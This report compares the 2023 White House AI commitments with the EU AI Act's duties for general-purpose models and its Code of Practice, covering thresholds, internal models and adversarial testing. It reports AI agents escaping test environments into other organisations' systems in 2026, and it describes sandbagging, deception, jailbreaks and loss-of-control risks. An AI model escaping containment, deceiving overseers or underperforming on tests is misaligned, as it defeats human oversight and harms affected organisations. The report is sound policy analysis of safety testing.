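# How the 2023 White House AI Commitments Compare with the EU's Obligations for General-Purpose AI

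## The pledges, the Act and the Code of Practice

In July 2023 seven American AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models for dangers, guard them against theft and publish reports on what they can do. The European Union was still negotiating its own law, the AI Act, which entered into force a year later. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers that offer the most capable models in Europe to do several of the same things. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the Act's requirements.

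### The White House pledges

President Biden's administration announced the pledges, made by seven companies, on 21 July 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien's commentary for the research organisation GovAI, divides the seven into established technology firms (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and AI laboratories (Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI). Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. They include a chip designer and several sellers of business software as well as developers of large models. Apple was the sixteenth and last company to join, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives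 Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records its signature on 26 July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of July 2023. It groups the eight commitments under safety (1 and 2), security (3 and 4) and trust (5 to 8). In brief, the companies promised to:

1. carry out red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, with their own staff and outside experts (testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously or fail, in order to find its weaknesses);
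2. share information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal insiders (the weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever copies them has the model);
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for instance through bounties;
5. develop watermarks or similar marks of origin, so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
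6. publish reports on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the uses it suits;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", among them climate change and cancer.

Some of the commitments are much more specific than others. On model weights, a company has to restrict access to people whose jobs require it and run a programme for detecting insider threats, and an auditor could check both. On societal risks, the detailed text amounts to a general promise to empower trust and safety teams and advance research, and it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break it.

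The pledges also have gaps. Ee and O'Brien point out that the companies did not agree on when to release a model's weights for anyone to download, a question that divided Meta from most of the others. Nor did they explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could run every test on the list, find something alarming, release the model anyway, and still comply with the letter of the pledge.

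The September 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, keeps the eight headings word for word but defines the models in scope differently. It also adds a sentence recognising that responsibilities vary with a company's role in developing AI, which makes sense for a group that includes firms like Nvidia and Palantir. In both versions, the companies intend the pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, but neither version specifies whose regulations would count.

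### The Act's chapter on general-purpose models

Most of the Act, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), concerns AI systems, which in practice means finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. Its requirements for these systems depend on what people use them for. Chapter V concerns the models inside the products, and its duties apply to a model regardless of its eventual use, as the European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025.

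Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. A large language model that writes, translates and programs is the standard case. Recital 98 adds a rough indication of size: at least a billion parameters, with training on a large amount of data. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the head of an EU law. It guides interpretation but imposes no duty.)

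The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU, whether for money or free of charge. The company can be based anywhere, so an American company that offers such a model in the EU is also a provider.

The Act has two tiers of duties. The first, in Article 53, applies to all providers, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current wording. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and supply this on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have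 a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, need not prepare the documentation for authorities or other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and training summary. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Systemic risk is what triggers the upper tier. The Act uses the term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission gives as examples the easier development of chemical or biological weapons and the loss of control over an autonomous model. The Act presumes a model to be in this class when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Its provider then owes everything in Article 53 and, under Article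 55, four things more. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, from an online edition of the Act that this non-profit maintains, sets them out in lettered points:

- (a) evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from developing the model;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
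- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers to investigate those providers also apply from that date, because they are in Chapter IX, which has no earlier starting date.

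For a year, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. During that time, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it received information from providers and pressed them to improve their practices. It still regards these talks as its first choice. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*.

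The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules are in Chapter III and cover uses such as recruitment. The dates for Articles 53 and 55 are unchanged, since the list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes no change to either article.

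### The Code of Practice

Chapter V of the Act gives little detail. Article 55, for example, requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity protection, which could mean anything from locked server rooms to defences against a foreign intelligence service. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice that describe how to comply.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the 2 May deadline in Article 56(9) and about three weeks before the duties began on 2 August. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then had to judge whether the Code was adequate. Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025), a law firm's briefing, dates the Commission's approval to 1 August.

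Independent experts wrote the Code, and the AI Office organised the process. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, from computer science, AI governance and law, reviewed submissions from a plenary of around 1,000 stakeholders. They led four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, and three on assessing systemic risk, limiting it by technical means and governing it inside the company. The European Commission did not let them address the definition of a general-purpose model, the threshold for systemic risk, the methods of enforcement or the level of fines, all of which it could settle by other means.

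The Code has three separately authored chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) matches them to the two tiers of the Act. The Transparency chapter has a form providers can use to document their models, and the Copyright chapter deals with the copyright policy. Both cover obligations in Article 53 and are open to every provider. The Safety and Security chapter covers obligations in Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

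Signing the code is voluntary because the duties come from the Act and bind a provider whether or not it signs. Providers that sign gain a ready-made way to show that they comply. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to rely on a code until a harmonised standard exists, which is a technical standard adopted by a European standards body at the Commission's request. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

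The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code. Seven of them also made the White House pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the original group, and Cohere and IBM from the September one. Meta, Inflection and Apple made the pledges but are not on the list. Absence from the list does not necessarily mean a company refused to sign, since some of the sixteen that made the pledges may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU.

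### Where the texts meet

The table lists each pledge with the closest provision of the Act and the corresponding chapter of the Code. A dash means there is no such provision or chapter.

| White House pledge | Nearest provision of the Act | Chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal and external red-teaming | Article 55(1)(a): evaluation, including adversarial testing | Safety and Security |
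| 2. Sharing information on risks | Article 55(1)(c), in part: reporting serious incidents | Safety and Security |
| 3. Protecting unreleased model weights | Article 55(1)(d): cybersecurity | Safety and Security |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Article 55(1)(d), loosely: no mention of bounties | Safety and Security |
| 5. Watermarking sound and images | Article 50(2), outside the duties for general-purpose models | — |
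| 6. Public reports on new models | Article 53(1)(a) and (b): documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model | Transparency |
| 7. Research on societal risks | — | — |
| 8. AI for "society's greatest challenges" | — | — |
| — | Article 53(1)(c): copyright policy | Copyright |
| — | Article 53(1)(d): public summary of training content | — |

Some of the obligations listed as nearest to a pledge match it only loosely. Pledge 2 is mostly about companies sharing information with one another. Ee and O'Brien report that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body for that purpose, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Article 55(1)(c) instead requires each company to report to its regulator, and only after a serious incident. The pledged reports are for the public, while most of the documentation that Article 53 requires goes to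 authorities on request or to business customers. The only document Article 53 requires every provider to publish is a summary of training content, a subject the pledges don't cover. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the Commission's template for this summary as mandatory, unlike the Code.

The EU regulates watermarking in a different part of the Act from its obligations for general-purpose models. Article 50, in Chapter IV, covers AI systems, so it applies to a company that offers an image generator whether or not that company made the underlying model. A company that makes both must comply with Chapter IV and the chapter on general-purpose models. The marking rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These rules have their own code of practice, separate from the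 Code for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's first list of its signatories has more than 180 names. Article 50(2) also covers AI-generated text, which the detailed wording of the American pledge leaves out.

The rows for pledges 7 and 8 are empty for different reasons. Bias and discrimination, the subjects of pledge 7, can still come up under Article 55, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A provider may therefore have to assess such harms, but Chapter V does not require it to research them. Pledge 8 is an aspiration about what companies should build, and Chapter V contains no similar provision.

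The American pledges do not cover copyright. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU Act requires providers to identify and respect the choices of authors and publishers who have opted out of data mining under the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The pledges do mention intellectual property in the passage on model weights, but they are referring to the companies' own.

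## Which models are covered, and from what moment

Both versions of the pledges cover a new model only if it is more powerful than older ones. The Act also uses the most advanced models of the day as a reference point, but it sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, so a company can tell whether a model will reach it before the model exists.

### The frontier clause in the pledges

In July 2023 the seven companies limited the pledges that mention particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 for image generation. The limit applies to red-teaming, the protection of weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, but not to the promises to share information and study societal risks.

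The clause does not define "overall more powerful" or appoint anyone to decide which models qualify. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and a great many models now exceed it. If it refers to the day a model is released, the threshold rises whenever a more powerful model comes out, and only a model more powerful than everything already released is covered. The second reading fits the word "frontier" better, but the text does not rule out the first.

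The September version of the White House text replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The July wording would have meant very little for a firm like Salesforce or Stability, which might never release a model that beat the whole industry. The September wording covers each company's new flagship models. Oddly, this includes a start-up's improvement on its own weak model but excludes a model from a leading laboratory that falls slightly below the laboratory's own best, however dangerous that model may be.

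### The Act's thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test for which models count as general-purpose under the Act. The model's training must have taken more than 10^23 operations, and the model must be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Exceptions are possible in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations.

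A model falls in the upper tier under Article 51(1) if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, especially before release, so Article 51(2) adds the presumption based on computation. Recital 111 describes computation as only one of several approximations of capability, and 10^25 as an initial threshold that the Commission should supplement with benchmarks and adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

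Estimating the number takes one line of arithmetic. For a standard large language model, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly over the threshold.

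A company can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip, at 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days. The company may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

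The count includes all computation that adds to the model's capabilities before deployment. If a company generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out red-teaming, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which a smaller one learns (a technique called distillation). A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a model that took far more computation to train and still have a low count.

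In such cases, the Commission may designate a model for the upper tier under Article 51(1)(b) if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

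Providers can contest the presumption too. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, for example by submitting benchmark results that show the model falls well short of the frontier. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards make a model harmless, because it considers the risk still present and the safeguards part of how the provider must manage it.

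The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, that threshold would be 4 × 10^24 operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

### Three invented models

Suppose three companies each release a language model on the same day. The first model is more capable than any already on the market. The second equals the best model already on the market and is the most capable its company has made. The third is small and far less capable than the other two, and its company already sells a much better one.

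| Model | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | July pledge | September pledge | Upper tier of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setter | 400 billion, 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follower | 200 billion, 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small model | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No | No |

The July pledge covers only models "more powerful than" the frontier, so it excludes a follower that merely equals it. This assumes that the frontier moves as new models are released. If it is fixed at July 2023, a follower released today would be covered. Under the moving standard, the follower's company could skip red-teaming and publish no report without breaking the pledge. This exclusion is defensible if a second equally capable model adds little danger, but that requires the second company's safeguards to be as good as the first's, which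 red-teaming would test.

The Act covers the follower on two grounds. Its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which is enough under Article 3(64), and its training compute is above 10^25 operations. The definition would still cover an equally capable model that a more efficient company trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. However, on the Commission's reading, only the compute threshold triggers the duty to notify, so the provider might not tell the Commission about that model.

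The small model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations, so its provider must still meet the basic duties in Article 53. If a start-up had made it instead, and it were the start-up's best model, the September pledge would also cover it. The company would then have promised outside red-teaming for a model that the EU leaves in its lower tier.

### A threshold that ages

The definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They accept that 10^25 may have been right when it applied to a handful of models, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed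 it within a few years, many of them far behind the most advanced models.

They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest it, consider thresholds based on capability, and make clear that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier. In its guidelines, published eight days after the Code, the Commission left the threshold at 10^25 but partly met the second request. It stated that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so a company that trains a copy of the follower two years later can argue that the frontier has advanced. But the company has to argue this separately for each model, and the guidelines set no deadline for the Commission to respond.

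### Lighter treatment for models like earlier ones

The Code also reduces the work for less worrying models in the upper tier. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for each risk separately, so a model could get lighter treatment for cyberattacks but still go through the full process for biological weapons.

Appendix 2 of the chapter sets conditions for both models. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The signatory must know it well, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

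- the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- the signatory knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If a model passes the comparison with a reference model, the signatory need not use independent external evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model passes for every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory also need not update the report every six months. In either case, the signatory still has to identify the risks and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to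 find another or complete the work it skipped.

The follower would probably not qualify by using the rival model it has caught up with as its reference. A signatory needs enough visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Under the European Commission text, this visibility is assumed only for a company's own models and for models about which it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. The rule therefore mostly helps companies that release variants of their own models, or models similar to one with public weights. Its weak point is that a model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to doubt its safety.

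### When the duties begin

The companies promised red-teaming for "all major public releases" of models in scope, and reports for significant new public releases. The main commitment that doesn't depend on a public release is the pledge to protect the weights of unreleased models. A company that builds a powerful model only for its own staff has therefore promised to protect the weights, but not to test the model.

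EU duties start much earlier, at least for a model that eventually reaches the market. Recital 114 of the Act calls for measures throughout the model's entire lifecycle, which the European Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before this run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period can start and end long before the model is ready for release.

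Signatories of the Code must finalize their Framework, the company-wide document on managing systemic risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. During development they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as a given amount of training compute. They complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market. Under Measure 4.2, they may sell a model, or continue to develop or use it, only if they have judged its risks acceptable.

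All this is in tension with Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The definition in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The provisions can be reconciled if release triggers the duties, which then also cover the model's earlier development. Under that reading, a company that releases a model must have managed its risks since pre-training. A company that only uses a model internally would have no such duties and would decide for itself how to manage the risks.

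### The dispute over internal models

This gap became a practical problem in summer 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role in its incident to a research model it used only internally, in its technical report. The Commission has since asked both companies for information, and lawyers dispute its authority to investigate.

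Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, reports that he also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development. Articles 2(8) and 2(1)(a) support his view. Article 2(1)(a) covers AI systems once a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, but general-purpose models only once a provider places them on the market.

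An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase. The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for customers in Europe and elsewhere. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission likens this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes sense as policy but has less clear support in the Act's text. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a break-in does not obviously count as supply. Article 3(65) does mention impact on the EU market, but as part of the definition of systemic risk, not as a test of which models the Act covers.

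The case for coverage is stronger where a company puts a model to regular work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, builds it in three steps:

1. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service so as to include supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union".
2. A model has to be part of a larger system, with tools and permissions, before it is much use to anyone, so a company that uses a model internally has usually put a system into service.
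3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.

On this argument, the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends on the first day of internal use, even if the model is never released publicly. The argument has two weaknesses. Its third step rests on a recital, which cannot add a duty, and "own use in the Union" is hard to establish when the staff who use the model work in California. Pistillo replies that the Act also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU, such as research results shared with a European office. But that rule, in Article 2(1)(c), concerns systems, so applying it to the model inside a system still depends on the recital.

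Recital 97 also gives the other side some support, since it says the duties do not apply to a company's own model in "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes from this that internal models are generally out of scope. But both conditions have to hold, and the European Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes most of the code behind a public chatbot could well be essential to that product, while one that exists only for experiments probably is not.

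A company might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. AI companies do a lot of research with their internal models, so this could be a large exemption. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which has lighter rules for small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions than for product development. On his reading, a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but a model used to improve the training of a future commercial model would not. He concedes that the line is blurry, since some scientific projects are large and basic research can end up in products.

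Scannell's reading therefore looks right for a model that has never left testing, unless the company later releases it. The Commission has a reasonable claim, under its guidelines, over a model that employees already use to build products. However, the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively.

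## Adversarial testing

All three texts require the developer of a covered model to test it by attacking it. They differ most in what the developer must do after testing. Under the pledge, a company only has to run the tests. Under the Act, it also has to reduce the risks it finds. Under the Code, it has to hold the model back if the remaining risk exceeds a limit it set beforehand.

### Pledge 1

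In the first pledge, the companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The detailed wording in the White House text makes this a promise to develop a testing regime for all major public releases of models in scope. The regime has to draw on "independent domain experts" and give significant attention to five areas:

- ways in which a model could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use;
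- its ability to help find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which may be worth keeping because it also helps defenders;
- the effects of letting it interact with other systems and use tools, including control of physical systems;
- its capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

A company that worked through this list in good faith would learn a lot about its model, but the pledge sets no standard for the work. It calls safety evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the companies promised to advance the research but not to test with any particular thoroughness. The pledge also doesn't define "independent". An institute with its own staff and methods would qualify, and presumably so would a biologist the company paid for a week of testing.

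Pledge 1 sets no deadline for testing. The companies promised testing "for" major releases, but not necessarily before them. Pledge 6 implies that testing comes before deployment, because the public reports should include the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". However, the commitments don't specify any test result that would make a model unfit, a gap Ee and O'Brien noticed.

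### The Act's testing duty

Article 55(1)(a), in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document their adversarial testing. Article 55(1)(b) requires them to mitigate systemic risks and the sources of those risks, whether the risks come from developing, releasing or using the model.

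Article 55 sets a quality standard for testing that rises as the field improves, and it requires providers to mitigate the risks they find. It does not specify how far they must reduce those risks. A provider that halves a risk has mitigated it, and the article does not forbid releasing a model whose remaining risk is still high. The Commission could argue that a provider who releases such a model has not mitigated enough, but it would have to do so case by case.

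Article 55 also does not specify who does the testing. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114* calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", with adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". *Annex XI*, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, also allows either kind. A provider must describe its evaluation strategies and results, including its criteria, its metrics and how it looked for limitations. It must describe "internal and/or external adversarial testing" only "where applicable".

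A provider can meet the EU AI Act's adversarial testing requirement using only its own staff, if that is appropriate for the model. The voluntary White House commitments are stricter on this one point, because the companies promised external red-teaming outright.

### The Code's procedure, step by step

The Code supplies most of what the Act leaves open. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Commitments 2 to 4 set out how the full assessment before release works:

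1. **Identify the risks.** The signatory lists possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which are systemic. It then adds four specified risks, whatever the list contains.
2. **Build scenarios.** For each risk, it describes how the harm could come about.
3. **Evaluate the model.** It gathers background information, for example from incident databases and expert interviews, and then tests the model. The methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, in order to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for.
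4. **Estimate probability and severity.** The signatory combines the scenarios and the evidence into an estimate, which can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".
5. **Compare the result with risk tiers.** The signatory's Framework must already define measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The comparison has to include a safety margin.
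6. **Decide.** The signatory may proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and go through the assessment again.

Step 5 includes a margin because the earlier steps can easily underestimate a risk. Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, the model may gain abilities after the test, and users may find a way around its safeguards. If a company's tier begins at a score of 60 on some test and its margin is ten points, the company would treat a model that scores 52 as already in the tier. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no method for calculating it.

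Safeguards count towards the decision, and Commitment 5 governs them. Examples include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted users access first. Safeguards must withstand attack, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and fine-tuning that removes its refusals. They must also suit the way the company releases the model. A filter on the company's servers does not protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the copy can leave the filter out.

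The company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed this out in a July 2025 analysis but considered the timing of the decision critical. Because signatories define their tiers in advance, they cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a launch already scheduled.

Measure 1.3 of the Code allows a signatory to update its Framework, so a company can still change the level of risk it considers acceptable. It must record how and why it made the change, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. These requirements make it difficult to change the level unnoticed, and they improve on the situation CSET described in 2025, when hardly any company had defined an acceptable level of risk.

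### How thorough the tests must be

Appendix 3 of the Code sets a quality standard for evaluations, which pledge 1 lacks. Evaluations need internal validity, meaning the result is accurate within the test. For instance, the sample must be large enough, and the test questions must not have been in the training data. Evaluations also need external validity, meaning the result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the evaluations.

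The most demanding requirement is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. A model that fails a task with a plain prompt may succeed with better instructions, more computing time, access to tools or extra training. Signatories must put in at least as much effort as the attackers in their own scenarios could. If a scenario involves a well-funded group that could fine-tune the model, the testers must fine-tune it too. Signatories must also minimise the risk of deception, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

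Where appropriate, evaluation teams must have access to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power, engineering support and time. For most risks and methods, the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period. Because this is an example, a signatory that allows two weeks does not automatically break the Code, but it needs a good explanation.

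The Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it internally. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A signatory does not need external testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

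The second exception could be wide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that qualified assessors are still few, which may limit how far the duty reaches in practice. A company that preferred to avoid outside assessors might also set security conditions that few could meet. Without an outside test, though, the company must count its absence as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and justify the omission in its Model Report.

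The duty continues after release. The signatory must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before an answer) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure. The closest White House commitment is the promise of bounties for people who report flaws.

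### Which risks the tests cover

The Code's list of risks overlaps heavily with the list in pledge 1, but some risks carry very different weight in the two.

| Risk or area | Pledge 1 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Named | Always assessed, together with nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Always assessed |
| Self-replication | Named | Always assessed, as part of loss of control |
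| Tool use and control of physical systems | Named | A possible source of other risks |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | An example to consider |
| Harmful manipulation | Not named | Always assessed |

In the Code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether because it deceives them, seeks power or improves itself. This is much broader than self-replication. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through personalised persuasion over a long conversation.

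Bias is less prominent in the EU's Code of Practice than in the White House commitments. The Code includes non-discrimination among more than a dozen examples for signatories to draw on when listing possible risks, and it names "discriminatory bias" as a tendency that can give rise to a risk. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models can also be biased. A provider could therefore reasonably conclude that bias falls outside the assessment. It could also reasonably include bias if its model were good enough for thousands of employers to trust it with decisions that weaker models could not make.

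Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives an example of this division. Anthropic tested for political bias and social stereotypes but reported these tests in a chapter on everyday safeguards, separate from the assessment of catastrophic risks.

The same card shows that testing for manipulation is still immature. Anthropic tested a version of the model without safeguards on simulated influence campaigns, and it scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. That classification is fair, but under the Code an inconclusive result is itself a reason for a wider safety margin.

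### A model that raises biological risk

The record-setter, the hypothetical model from the earlier comparison, is more capable than anything on the market. Suppose its tests show that it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. All the rules cover the model, but they lead to different obligations.

| Obligation | Pledge 1 | The Act alone | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
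| Test for biological risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use outside testers | Yes | As appropriate | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Reduce the risk | No | Yes, to no stated level | Yes, to a level set in advance |
| Withhold the model if the risk remains too high | No | Not expressly | Yes |

Under the pledge, the company commits only to testing the model with outside experts. Under pledge 6, it also commits to publishing a report, which may omit findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. These pledges then allow it to release the model with no safeguards. Few companies would do so, because their own policies, concern for their reputation or other laws would deter them.

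Under the Act alone, the company must take steps to reduce the risk, such as training the model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens and adding a filter. The Commission decides whether those steps are sufficient, and the company may not find out until after the launch.

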